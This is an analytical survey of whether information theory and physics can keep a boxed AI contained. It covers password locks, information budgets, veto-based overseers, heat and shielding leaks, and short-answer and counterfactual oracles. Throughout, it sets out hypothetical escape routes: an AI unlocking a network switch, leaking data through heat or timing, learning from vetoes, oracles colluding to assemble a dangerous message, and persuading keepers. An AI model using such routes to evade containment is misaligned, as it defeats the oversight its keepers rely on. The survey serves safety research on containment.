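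Wentworth's first example used the exclusive-or operation (XOR), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A staircase lamp with a switch at each end works this way, and is on only when the switches are in different positions. Suppose the upper switch is equally likely to be in either position, and a woman at the bottom can see neither it nor the lamp. Whatever she does with the lower switch, the lamp has a 50% chance of being on, so she performs no optimization. If she can see the upper switch, she can turn the lamp on or off as she likes. One bit of observation gives her one bit of optimization, as the conjecture predicts.

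Wentworth then found a counterexample, building on attempts by a commenter. A channel can carry a message of 1 million bits only if the sender enters a random 50-bit password. If the password is wrong, the receiver gets only zeros. A sender who has to guess has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being right, so the expected throughput is 1,000,000/2⁵⁰, which is about 2⁻³⁰ bits, or a billionth of a bit. A sender who knows the password can send all million bits. Fifty bits of observation therefore add almost a million bits of optimization, and a longer message would make the gain arbitrarily large.

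*Capacity with Causal and Non-Causal Side Information*, a 2005 information theory paper, had already proved a similar result. One bit of extra information about a channel adds at most one bit of capacity if the receiver gets it, but can add an unlimited amount if the transmitter gets it. In the lock example, a receiver who learns the password after the sender has guessed wrong still cannot recover the message. The conjecture is therefore true for an observer who only interprets what happens, but false for an agent who can act on the information, as a boxed AI with any output can.

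The gain is still limited, because an agent that lacks information can guess. If it guesses n bits at random, it will be right once in 2ⁿ times and then do as well as an informed agent. Seeing those bits can therefore multiply its throughput by at most 2ⁿ and add at most n + 2 bits. The lock comes close to this limit. The added bits are needed for the staircase lamp, where throughput starts at zero and doubling it would still give zero. Each observed bit can roughly double what an agent achieves, whereas the conjecture allowed it to add only one bit.

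### Why the lock does not break the control theorem

The lock example also seems to contradict Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, which allows at most one bit of control for each bit observed, on top of the open-loop term B. Suppose the lock protects a file of 1 million random bits. The right password replaces the file with a message of the agent's choice, and a wrong one leaves it unchanged. An agent that knows the password removes all 1 million bits of the file's entropy, while one that guesses removes only about 2⁻³⁰ bits.

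B covers every starting distribution, including those in which the password is certain. If the password were always fifty zeros, an agent that always entered fifty zeros would replace the file every time without observing anything, so B is 1 million bits. With 50 bits of observation, the theorem allows a reduction of 1,000,050 bits, and the informed agent achieves 1,000,000.

So the theorem is correct, but it barely limits an agent in a world with locks. For this file, it would allow complete control with no observation. Measuring B from the actual starting distribution would give a much stricter limit, but the five-digit example in *Proof Explained* rules that out.

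*Do-Divergence* gives a related bound that is more informative about locks. It compares an agent with a blind copy that takes each action just as often but ignores what it observes. The difference between their results, measured by KL divergence, cannot exceed the mutual information between the agent's observations and its actions.

The original application is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that sorts gas molecules into one half of a container by opening and closing a tiny door. If the demon works the door blindly, each molecule is equally likely to end up in either half, so the probability that all n end up on the right is 1 in 2ⁿ. To put them all there reliably, the demon needs at least n bits of information.

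By the same reasoning, any agent that always succeeds needs at least log₂(1/q) bits, where q is the probability that its blind copy would succeed. For the lock, q is 2⁻⁵⁰, so the minimum is 50 bits, the length of the password. This is a sounder basis for Shovelain and Mckernon's minimum than the amount of change the agent causes, but the result can be uncomfortably low. If blind actions would lead to an escape once in a million times, the bound rules out guaranteed escape only for an AI with fewer than 20 bits of relevant information, and two and a half characters of ordinary text can hold 20 bits.

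### A lock in a world that never erases anything

A lock that overwrites a file destroys the file's old contents. But physical laws are thought to be reversible at the smallest scale, so in principle the past could always be recovered from the present. The pseudonymous blogger dr s (2023) asked in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* whether a lock could still give so much leverage in a reversible world.

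The model world is a string of N bits that changes according to a fixed, reversible rule. An agent can set the bits in one region, knows the bits in another and wants to write a message into a target region. The rule uses Fredkin gates, which swap two bits if a third bit is 1. The simplest lock compares one key bit, set by the agent, with one lock bit. It also needs two prepared "fuel" bits, a 0 followed by a 1. It works in three steps:

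1. If the key bit is 1, swap the two fuel bits.
2. If the lock bit is 1, swap the two fuel bits.
3. If the second fuel bit is now 1, swap the agent's message bit with the target bit.

If the key and lock bits are equal, the fuel bits swap twice or not at all, so the second fuel bit is still 1 and the message goes through. If the key and lock bits differ, the fuel bits swap once and the target doesn't change.

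The conclusion was that a single observed bit can still unlock any amount of optimization, but doing so uses up the fuel bits, so the agent cannot rely on them again. That limit on reuse applies to an agent that is unsure of its key. One that is certain of a match could reuse the fuel, because a match leaves the two bits as 0 and 1. With a more elaborate gate that has two controlling bits, this lock needs no fuel.

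However, writing the message uses up prepared bits whichever gate is chosen. The last step swaps two bits, so the target's unknown contents end up where the message was. Writing a million bits takes a million prepared bits and leaves a million unknown ones in their place. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* makes the general point that, under reversible laws, an agent can reduce the entropy of part of the world but not of the whole. This limit helps the keepers little unless they can also deprive the AI of prepared bits, and every blank memory chip contains billions of them.

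The agent also has to know the rules of its world. One objection to the lock example is that a stolen password to an online game is useless to someone who knows nothing about the game, so the thief's knowledge of the game should count too. In the model of dr s, that knowledge can be larger than the message or far smaller, depending on how regular the rules are.

In a world of about 4 million bits, specifying the position of any bit takes 22 bits. With the two-control gate, each swap involves four positions and takes 88 bits to describe, so a list of a million separate swaps would take 88 million bits. But the rule "if the key matches, swap these two blocks" takes only about 108 bits, 88 for the positions and 20 for the length of the blocks. The real laws of nature are regular in the same way. A chemist who knows which catalyst helps turn nitrogen and hydrogen into ammonia can use that one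 fact in every factory.

### Follow-up information

Shovelain and Mckernon knew about the lock example but argued that their limit still applies to a boxed AI. In their view, a password is useful only because it gives access to more information. When an agent first learns a password, it is limited by the information in the password plus whatever it already knew. Since the keepers also limit any information that follows, the AI could not exploit what it had unlocked.

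This is a good answer if the password opens a library. An AI that learns the password gains little as long as the keepers still control how many pages it can read. In the lock example, though, the million bits go out, and the sender needs nothing further from outside to write them.

One could defend the reply by counting the message as something the sender already knew, which would bring the total to 1,000,050 bits, enough to account for the result. But the message need not contain any information about the outside world. It could be a million random digits, or a long computer program that the AI works out from a short description of its purpose. Limiting what an AI knows about its surroundings does not limit the length of either.

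The reply is weakest when the password opens the box itself. If 50 bits are enough to switch on a network connection, the AI can remove the limit on follow-up information and then receive it. The keepers therefore need a separate reason to believe the AI cannot reach the switch.

### Information that is not used up

The budget formula subtracts information that the AI has used, and control theory includes something similar. In the controlled-NOT example, the controller's record of the bit's old value no longer helps predict the new value, because the new value is always 0. Touchette and Lloyd proved more generally that, if every action removes the same amount of entropy, a controller gets the full benefit of its information exactly when its action and the system's final state have no mutual information left.

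Information expires in this way only when acting on it changes the fact it describes. Using a door code does not change it, and an AI that has persuaded one guard still knows what persuades guards. One-time passwords expire after use, but most of what an AI could learn about computers, people and physics stays true however often the AI relies on it.

Keepers who subtract information once the AI has used it will underestimate what the AI can do. If the AI learns a 50-bit password and uses it once, the formula can return the AI's balance to its earlier level, even though the AI can still open the lock. A safe budget counts everything the AI has ever received. If information keeps arriving at a steady rate, that total will eventually exceed any fixed limit unless the keepers erase the AI's memory.

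### Harm without much information

Touchette and Lloyd's theorem limits how far an agent can reduce entropy, but much harm increases entropy. Anyone who can write to a disk can ruin the database on it by filling it with random digits, though restoring the database would require knowing what was in it. An agent that wants a particular arrangement can also destroy what is there and build from scratch, without having to understand the original.

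A boxed AI can do damage only through its outputs. The bound from *Do-Divergence* implies that the less likely random output is to cause a disaster, the more information the AI needs to cause one reliably. If its only output is a line of text that a cautious person reads, random output is very unlikely to cause a disaster, so a reliable attack takes a lot of information. If the AI controls two valves in a chemical plant and one of the four settings causes an explosion, choosing a setting at random causes it a quarter of the time, and 2 bits are enough to cause it every time. Limiting information therefore protects best against elaborate plans, while protection against simple destruction depends mainly on what the AI's outputs are connected to.

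### The size of a trained model's initial stock

The AI in the example at the start of this section began with 200 bits of information, but a modern language model starts with far more. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings to measure how much a language model can store. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. As the researchers enlarged the training set, the amount each model memorized rose and then levelled off.

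The ceiling was about 3.6 bits per parameter, a parameter being one of the adjustable numbers inside the model. It averaged 3.51 bits when the researchers stored each parameter in 16 binary digits, and 3.83 bits when they used 32. At 3.6 bits each, a model with a trillion parameters can hold

10¹² × 3.6 = 3.6 trillion bits,

or about 450 gigabytes. At 800 bits per 100-character question, it would take 4.5 billion questions to supply as much information again. At one question per second, that would take more than 140 years. Limiting what such a model reads after training hardly changes the total.

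The estimate is rough because Morris and colleagues' capacity figures come from models with up to about 7 million parameters, and applying them to a trillion means extrapolating by a factor of more than 100,000. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, based on this work and on an earlier estimate of about 2 bits that used invented facts. It also cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. A guarantee would have to assume the worst case, in which every binary digit of storage holds information. For a trillion parameters of 16 binary digits each, that is 16 trillion bits.

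Most of this stock is useless for any particular escape, which suggests a better version of the budget argument. If the keepers choose a 50-bit password by tossing coins after training ends, the model's trillions of bits contain nothing about it. Unless the password leaks, an AI of any intelligence has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of guessing it on each attempt. By limiting the number of attempts, the keepers can get a real guarantee, but only for that lock. The AI's general knowledge may still help it find a flaw in the software around the lock or influence someone who knows the password. Removing that knowledge means changing what the model learns in training, which researchers have tried to do by filtering the training data.

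### Limiting what an AI can work out

The budget argument puts no limit on the AI's reasoning, only on its data. Another scheme also tries to limit reasoning, because an AI with little data about a person but a lot of computing power might still work out how that person thinks. The aim is to let the AI think freely about a problem such as curing cancer while preventing it from modelling the human who will approve or reject its plan.

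In this scheme, an overseer must approve each computation before the AI runs it. The overseer is a program that predicts the human at least as well as the AI can. It estimates how much the result would improve its own predictions, and vetoes the computation if the improvement is too large. The results of approved computations go into a shared store. The argument for safety is that if the store ever contained enough for the AI to predict the human, the overseer could predict the human too, and would have stopped the process earlier.

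The scheme's inventor found several serious flaws in it. One is that data and computation can substitute for each other. A simple learning program with many records of human behaviour could find ways to manipulate people without running a computation that looks like a detailed model of a person. The overseer therefore has to limit both observations and reasoning.

Vetoes also leak information. The AI learns from a rejection that the computation's result would have been informative about the human, and from an approval that it would not. Each decision can reveal up to 1 bit, so an AI that makes a thousand well-chosen requests could learn up to 1,000 bits from the decisions alone, bypassing the store that the overseer is guarding.

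Another problem is that the overseer counts only what it does not yet know as information. If it can already predict the human perfectly, no computation improves its predictions, and it approves everything. As the store grows, the overseer also needs more time to read it. With that extra time, it may find that older results that seemed harmless when it approved them now reveal a great deal about the human. An approved computation might even contain a powerful AI, which could look for errors in the overseer's predictions.

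Even a perfect overseer would have to measure the right thing. Suppose the human answers either with a simple "yes" or with a "no" and a long explanation. The AI could become certain which plans get a "yes" while becoming less certain how the human would word a refusal. Its total uncertainty about the human's answers might not fall, even though it has learned what it needs to get a plan approved.

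The most basic difficulty is that anything useful to people also carries information about them. To find a plan that a human will approve, the AI has to learn something about what that human approves of. Even a general tool, such as a faster way to solve equations, could help the AI model both a disease and the human. If the overseer forbids everything informative about people, the AI can do little useful work.

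The problem is worst when success means pleasing a person, because a good answer and a manipulative one can both earn approval. It hardly arises with a formal mathematical proof, which the AI can find without knowing anything about the person who asked.

### Withholding dangerous information and delaying the rest

In the milder version of input boxing, keepers withhold only dangerous information. To carry out a plan with several steps, an AI has to know how its first action will change the world, how its next action will change the result, and so on until it reaches its goal. The keepers would therefore hide some part of this chain and let the AI learn about everything else.

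The keepers lose the guarantee because they have to recognise every dangerous chain, including those that only a more intelligent agent would think of. Armstrong's objection that an AI can infer hidden facts also applies, so the proposal is more promising for information that nobody can deduce, such as a randomly chosen password, than for knowledge of chemistry or software.

Shovelain and Mckernon also suggested delaying information, an idea they credited to Deric Cheng. An AI that receives everything 24 hours late would be much weaker at tasks that depend on speed, such as exploiting the stock market. The balanced rod from the discussion of the data-rate theorem shows how quickly some information loses its value. A deviation grows about 23-fold each second, so a measurement accurate to 1 millimetre predicts the position only to within 23 millimetres a second later. After two seconds, the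 uncertainty is about half a metre, and the measurement is useless for keeping the rod upright.

Slower processes are much less sensitive to delay. In the reversible world of dr s, an agent that does not know all the rules gradually loses track of the bits it once knew, but this can take a very long time if the world is large and few of its rules are unknown. The layout of a building or a flaw in widely used software may stay the same for months. A one-day delay would prevent an AI from reacting to events as they happen, which would also make it useless for emergencies and live conversation. But it would hardly hinder a patient AI whose plan depends on facts that rarely change.

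## What thermodynamics and physics limit

Thermodynamics appears to imply that handling information takes energy. The idea goes back to the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who imagined a demon that sorts gas molecules with a tiny door. If the demon lets fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other, half of the container becomes hot and the other half cold, and an engine can run on the difference. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls, yet the demon seems to lower it just by knowing whether each approaching molecule is fast or slow.

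### The price of a bit

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box held at a constant temperature. His engine repeats four steps:

1. Slide a partition into the middle of the box.
2. Observe which half contains the molecule, which gives 1 bit of information.
3. Attach a weight so that the molecule lifts it by pushing the partition towards the empty half.
4. Remove the partition at the end of the box, so that the molecule can again be anywhere.

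The molecule draws heat from its surroundings as it pushes, and each cycle yields up to kT ln 2 of work, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At 300 K (27 °C), kT ln 2 is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The engine seems to turn heat into work with no other effect, which the second law forbids. Rolf Landauer's 1961 work led to the standard explanation. After each cycle the operator's memory holds a bit, and resetting it turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The microscopic laws of physics never merge two states, so the difference has to survive somewhere, usually in the random motion of molecules. By Landauer's principle, erasing a bit therefore releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, which equals the work the engine gained. At 300 K, one watt permits at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures per second.

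Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information, but physics sets no minimum for each step of reasoning. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that any computation can be done entirely in reversible steps, whose inputs can be worked out from their outputs. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) notes that a reversible computer can, in principle, clear its working memory without giving off heat by running its computation backwards.

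Some philosophers doubt that information helps explain why Maxwell's demon fails. John D. Norton argues that it complicates the thermodynamic analysis and contributes nothing. In *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, Bennett concedes that Landauer's principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but he still finds it useful for explaining the demon's failure. The dispute hardly affects boxing, which has to limit what an AI can do rather than how much heat it gives off.

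### Energy gained from information

Sagawa and Ueda (2007), in *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control*, generalised Szilard's result. For a system in contact with surroundings at temperature T, they proved that

work extracted ≤ −ΔF + kT ln 2 · I,

where I is the information gained by measurement, in bits, and −ΔF is the most work the same change could yield without any measurement. The bound resembles Touchette and Lloyd's control theorem, with energy in place of entropy. It does not break the second law, because the controller has to pay for processing its information.

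The original proof assumed, among other things, that the feedback step is reversible. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) derives work limits for general measurement and feedback without that assumption. According to *Quantum and Information Thermodynamics* (2016), experiments have confirmed the classical form of the bound, and physicists seldom state the conditions the bound places on the measurement.

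Real engines can fall well short of it. Leighton and colleagues analysed an experiment in which a controller lifts a microscopic bead against gravity by moving a laser trap whenever random collisions push the bead upwards. The bead needs time to settle in the trap, which limits the power. By their formula, the engine in the experiment could produce at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ watts at room temperature, even with unlimited information.

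These results limit how much energy an agent can extract with information, but not how much harm it can do. If all of the roughly 3.6 trillion bits in a trillion-parameter model described the positions of molecules in Szilard engines, the engines would yield about 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift a one-milligram grain of sand by a millimetre. But someone who learns the 50-bit code for a dam's floodgates can release the whole reservoir, because the water already stores the energy.

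### The ultimate limits of computation

Physics also limits how fast a computer can run and how much it can store. In 1962 Hans-Joachim Bremermann derived a maximum processing rate from a computer's mass. His reasoning drew heavy criticism, though Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, thought other derivations partly vindicated his result.

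In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd derived a computer's maximum speed from a theorem on how quickly a quantum system can change from one distinguishable state to another. A computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Splitting the work among many processors doesn't raise the total. Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram, one-litre computer, counting all of its mass as usable energy.

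| Limit for one kilogram | Value |
|---|---|
| Bremermann's processing rate | 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second |
| Lloyd's maximum speed | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second |
| Lloyd's maximum memory, in one litre | 2.1 × 10³¹ bits |
| Bekenstein's storage bound, for a one-litre sphere | 1.6 × 10⁴² bits |
| Lloyd's estimate for ordinary matter | about 10⁴⁰ operations per second, 10²⁵ bits |

Under Bekenstein's bound, a system of energy E and radius R can hold at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant and c is the speed of light. *How does the entropy/information bound work* traces the bound to a thought experiment in which someone lowers an object to the edge of a black hole. If the object held more information than the bound allows, this would seem to reduce total entropy. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) calls the bound a conjecture and describes counterexamples under some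 definitions of its terms.

None of these limits is low enough to contain an AI. Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain range from about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations per second. Even at the higher figure, Lloyd's computer of ordinary matter could match 10²² brains. His faster machine would be a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, and correcting its errors alone would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about as much as the Sun radiates.

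Physical limits are more useful for protecting secrets. A computer with the mass of the Earth, running at Lloyd's maximum speed and testing one key per operation, would try every 256-bit key in about 36 seconds. With 512-bit keys, it would need about 10⁷¹ years. A logically omniscient AI would not have to search, but a physical one might. These times assume that the AI tries keys one by one. It could instead find a flaw in the cipher, or use a quantum computer, which needs only about the square root of the number of trials.

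### Superintelligence and perpetual motion

Neil Lawrence, a computer scientist at Cambridge, argues that entropy makes some promises about superintelligence impossible to keep. His 2025 essay *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* compares companies investing in superintelligence to imaginary carmakers of 1925 promising a car that needs no fuel. A footnote limits this criticism to a "superintelligence singularity".

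Lawrence (2025), in *The Inaccessible Game*, developed mathematics that he hoped would support the comparison. The paper describes an abstract system that nobody can observe from outside. The entropies of its separate variables always add up to the same total, while the entropy of the whole system rises as fast as this rule allows. With further assumptions about large systems, he derived Landauer's principle. He did not derive any limit on what an AI can do. He also acknowledged gaps in the mathematics, including a restriction to one family of probability distributions that he had not proved necessary.

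His March 2026 talk, *Information, Energy and Intelligence*, connects the mathematics to AI more directly. A system that improves itself has to acquire, store, process and erase information. Each of these takes physical resources, so Lawrence concluded that self-improvement cannot continue without limit. He accepted that AI could still transform the world, as the combustion engine did within its own limits. In October, Lawrence returned to the comparison with perpetual motion in *Information and Intelligence* (2026), but put it as a question.

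The argument rules out unlimited intelligence, but an AI does not need unlimited intelligence to outwit its keepers. Lawrence's own figures show that physical limits still allow a great deal of computation. He calculated that a brain-scale computation, at 10¹⁵ operations per second and one erasure per operation, would use about 100 joules in a year at Landauer's limit, as much as a 100-watt bulb uses in a second. He noted that this leaves out the energy needed to acquire and move data, and that a real brain uses about 20 watts. Even at 20 watts each, a one-megawatt data centre could power 50,000 brain-scale computations.

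### Why a running computer cannot be sealed

A perfect box would let nothing in or out, including energy. A running computer needs power, and nearly all of that power turns into heat that has to leave. A one-kilowatt computer made of 50 kilograms of steel, sealed inside perfectly insulating walls, would warm by about one degree every 25 seconds and overheat within an hour. Putting a battery inside the box would remove the need for a power cable, but the computer would still overheat.

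Reversible computing would reduce the heat but wouldn't solve the problem. Any real computer makes errors, and Lloyd points out that correcting each wrong bit releases at least kT ln 2 of energy into the surroundings. A reversible computer that never made an error could avoid this in principle, but its operators would still have to open a channel to read its answer.

Energy that crosses the boundary carries information whenever its amount or timing depends on what the computer is doing. A computer gives off more heat when it is busy than when it is idle, and a thermometer outside the box can detect the difference. Keepers can weaken this link by making the computer draw constant power, or by surrounding it with a large mass that evens out the temperature. To remove it completely, they would have to make the heat flow exactly independent of the computation. The surroundings also affect the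 computer, because changes in the supply voltage or the room's temperature alter how its circuits behave. Finding out how much information real machines leak requires measurement, but physics alone rules out a running computer with no connection to its surroundings.

### How much gets through a shield

Shannon's formula for a channel with random noise shows how much a weak signal can carry:

C = B · log₂(1 + P/N),

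where B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the channel uses), P is the power of the received signal and N is the power of the noise. Heat alone produces noise of power kTB. A wider band lets in more noise but also gives the sender more room, and the capacity keeps rising towards

C = P / (kT ln 2).

Each bit therefore costs at least kT ln 2 of received energy, the same amount as in Landauer's principle.

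Suppose a computer behind a shield puts one watt into a signal. Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and every 10 decibels cut the power to a tenth. At 300 K, the most that could get through is:

| Reduction by the shield | Power outside | Maximum capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 decibels | 10⁻¹⁰ watts | 3.5 × 10¹⁰ bits per second |
| 150 decibels | 10⁻¹⁵ watts | 350,000 bits per second |
| 200 decibels | 10⁻²⁰ watts | 3.5 bits per second |
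| 250 decibels | 10⁻²⁵ watts | 3 bits per day |
| 300 decibels | 10⁻³⁰ watts | 1 bit in 91 years |

These figures are upper limits that assume unlimited bandwidth, the best possible code, no noise except heat, and a receiver that catches all the power passing through the shield. A real receiver would catch only a small part of that power, and somebody outside would have to be trying to decode the signal. With a bandwidth of one megahertz, the capacity behind 100 decibels of shielding falls from 35 billion to about 15 million bits per second. Behind 200 decibels it stays at 3.5 bits per second, because a signal that weak gains almost nothing from a wider band. Colder surroundings would make containment harder, since less heat means less noise.

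Better shielding reduces the capacity but never to zero, so keepers also have to consider how long the computer will run. At 3.5 bits per second, a 50-bit password leaks in about 14 seconds and 14 megabytes leak in a year. At one bit in 91 years, the leak is negligible for almost any purpose. But the calculation covers only the path that the shield blocks, and a metal wall that stops radio waves does not stop signals in the power cable.

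### Limits that bind any intelligence

Some physical limits apply to every agent. Information cannot travel faster than light in a vacuum, so nobody on Earth can learn of an event on the Sun in less than about eight minutes. Over distances on Earth, this limit barely helps an AI's keepers, because light could cover the distance to the opposite side of the planet in 0.07 seconds.

Places can also be causally disconnected, meaning no signal from one can ever reach the other. Bekenstein and Schiffer describe how acceleration can block communication. If a spacecraft accelerated forever at the rate of a falling stone on Earth, light starting more than about a light-year behind it would never catch up. An AI on board could receive nothing from that region, though it could still send messages back.

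Noise gives keepers a more practical limit, through a theorem called the data-processing inequality. Suppose a fact X affects some data Y, and someone calculates a result Z from Y without any other access to X. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y).

Since Z comes from Y alone, Y and Z together give no more information about X than Y does. Z by itself cannot give more than the two together, so it cannot give more than Y.

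For example, the wire that flips 10% of its digits has a capacity of 0.53 bits per use. If its output passes through a second such wire, 18% of the digits arrive wrong and the capacity falls to 0.32 bits. No analysis of the final output can recover the lost capacity.

The theorem assumes that the AI has no other source of information about X. Suppose someone encrypts a message by combining each bit with a random key bit using exclusive-or. Neither the encrypted text nor the key alone gives any information about the message, but anyone who has both can recover all of it. Similarly, an AI cannot use a blurred photograph alone to recover detail that the blur removed, but it may recognise the person from its training data. Keepers who rely on noise or deletion therefore have to account for every other copy of the information and every clue to it.

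Erasing a signal also does not, in principle, destroy the information in it. By the reasoning behind Landauer's principle, an erased bit leaves traces in the motion of molecules. Recovering it from the air of a room would require tracking an astronomical number of molecules, which is a strong practical barrier but not a logical one. A randomly chosen password that never enters the AI's surroundings is therefore safer than one that somebody has entered and erased.

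### Whether new physics could weaken the limits

The data-processing inequality is a mathematical theorem, so no discovery in physics can refute it, though one could show that keepers have applied it wrongly, for example because a signal they believed lost had another way out. The light-speed limit and the second law of thermodynamics rest instead on physical evidence. That evidence is very strong, but physicists have had to revise other limits.

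In classical physics, nothing that falls into a black hole can send information out again, so a black hole would be a perfect box. Quantum theory showed that black holes radiate, and Lloyd describes work in string theory suggesting that the radiation carries the information out in altered form. He also mentions that John von Neumann supposed in the 1950s that every logical operation must give off kT ln 2 of heat, but reversible computing later showed that this was wrong.

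Quantum theory has changed the limits on noisy channels less. *The classical capacity of quantum thermal noise channels to within 1.45 bits* (2012) proves that quantum methods can add at most about 1.45 bits per channel use to a rate already known to be achievable in thermal noise. That is a small gain for a strong signal, but the bound does not rule out a large proportional gain for a signal that carries far less than one bit per use. The minimum energy of kT ln 2 per bit still applies.

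Keepers probably have more to fear from familiar physics they have overlooked. Every capacity calculation starts from a list of the ways a computer affects its surroundings, and no theorem guarantees that the list is complete. A more intelligent AI could find a way to send information that is not on the list, without breaking any law of nature.

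## Short answers and screened answers: what can be proved about outputs

Even a box without leaks must let answers out to be useful. The AI's keepers can control this channel more than they can control heat or radio waves, because they can limit an answer's length and reject it before anyone reads it.

### Counting the possible answers

An AI whose only output is k bits can send at most 2ᵏ messages. Each message leads to one course of events outside, or to one set of probabilities over possible courses if chance plays a part. The AI can therefore choose among at most 2ᵏ futures, however intelligent it is and however much it knows.

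The same count limits how far a malicious choice can raise the risk of a disaster. Suppose a random k-bit answer would lead to disaster with probability p. Since p is the average over all 2ᵏ answers, no single answer can have a probability above 2ᵏ · p. If a random 10-bit answer leads to disaster one time in a million, the worst one does so at most about one time in a thousand. With 20 bits, the limit is above 100% and therefore useless.

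| Output | Bits | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 2 |
| One of four approved options | 2 | 4 |
| A three-digit number | about 10 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 characters of English | about 1,000 | about 10³⁰¹ |

The last row assumes that English carries roughly one bit per character, because a reader can guess most letters from the ones before. That is an average for ordinary prose, which an AI need not write. If its keepers accept any of the 95 characters on a standard keyboard, each character can carry up to 6.6 bits, so a guarantee has to assume that 1,000 characters can carry about 6,600 bits.

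Short outputs are useful mainly because people can examine every possible answer before they ask the question, which they could not do with 10³⁰¹ possible letters of advice. A doctor who lets an AI choose among four approved drugs knows that the worst it can do is pick the least suitable one.

### What counting does not cover

A very short output can still be disastrous, as with the two valves in the chemical plant. An AI that picks one of a thousand tested cake recipes sends about five times as many bits as one that sets those valves, yet it can do almost no harm. The keepers therefore have to work out the worst allowed answer themselves rather than rely on a limit on length.

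Twenty yes-or-no answers can form more than a million different sequences, so limiting each answer does little to limit the total information unless the number of answers is also limited. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes a trade-off between the detail in each answer and the number of questions. An oracle that may state a probability to three significant figures has more room for a hidden message, but its users need fewer follow-up questions.

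The timing of an answer carries information too. If an oracle can reply "yes" or "no" at any second within a minute, it has 120 possible outputs and can send up to 6.9 bits instead of 1. Silence would add one more possible output. Paul Christiano, later a prominent AI alignment researcher, suggested a remedy in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). A filter accepts messages only during the first ten minutes and always reports the result after exactly ten minutes. If it also treats silence as a "no", the oracle can again send at most 1 bit.

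### Oracles with few answers

The two designs in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assume a deliberately pessimistic case in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it values escape above everything else, and at least one message would get people to release it.

Their low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a list of answers its keepers believe are safe. To allow more general answers, the keepers can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and accept only answers shorter than that. The counting argument then proves that the oracle has few possible answers, but their safety depends on the estimate.

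The list also has to be useful. Suppose it names the companies on a stock exchange, and the keepers want to know which share will do best over the next week. They reward the oracle according to how its choice ranks at the end of the week:

reward = (number of companies − rank) / (number of companies − 1).

With 101 companies, the oracle earns a reward of 1 for picking the best share, 0.5 for the 51st best and 0 for the worst. It could work out what the keepers want from the list and the reward, without anyone putting the question into words.

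This works badly if the answer influences the result. Investors may buy a share because the oracle named it, which makes the prediction come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose best answer stays the best after people hear it. Questions are most dangerous when an oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

Some questions also need a comparison. To find out whether an oracle is good at choosing research projects, the keepers could fund its choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turns out. They can judge the results entirely subjectively.

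Splitting a long answer between several oracles can undo the protection of short answers. Suppose the keepers trust any 5-bit message but have a question with 1,024 possible answers, so the answer takes 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first half and another for the second. Each half comes from a list of 32 messages that the keepers have approved, but the combined answer is one of 1,024 messages that nobody has examined.

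If the keepers can check and reward the first half of an answer before they ask for the second, neither oracle gains by cooperating with the other. If they can only check the complete answer, each oracle might supply half of a dangerous message, and both would benefit from the escape. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that each oracle care only about the reward for its next answer. Boxing was supposed to make such conditions on an oracle's aims unnecessary, though the limit on the number of messages holds without this one.

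### Oracles rewarded only for answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke can write answers of any length. It is safe, if it is, because persuading people earns it nothing. The procedure has three steps:

1. The oracle predicts some quantity, such as a company's profit.
2. In a small, randomly chosen fraction of cases, the system hides the prediction from everyone. An automated judge waits for the true figure and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure.
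3. In all other cases, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the prediction.

An oracle that maximises this reward acts as if nobody will ever read its answer, because the answer does not affect the reward when somebody does read it.

The reward also has to give the oracle a reason to forecast honestly. One suitable choice is minus the square of the error. If a profit will be 10 or 20 with equal probability, a forecast of 15 gets an average reward of −25, while a forecast of 10 gets −50. The best forecast is always the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities in a world where nobody reads the forecast.

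Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Announcing a forecast changed the profit to 70% of its original value plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 without an announcement therefore earned 7.8 if the network announced 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on announced ones. For that company, an announced forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but training did not reward the network for finding it.

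*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the result with a causal diagram. The oracle's reward depends only on a hypothetical world in which nobody reads the answer, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual one. This design is especially useful for warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out to be false because someone acted on them.

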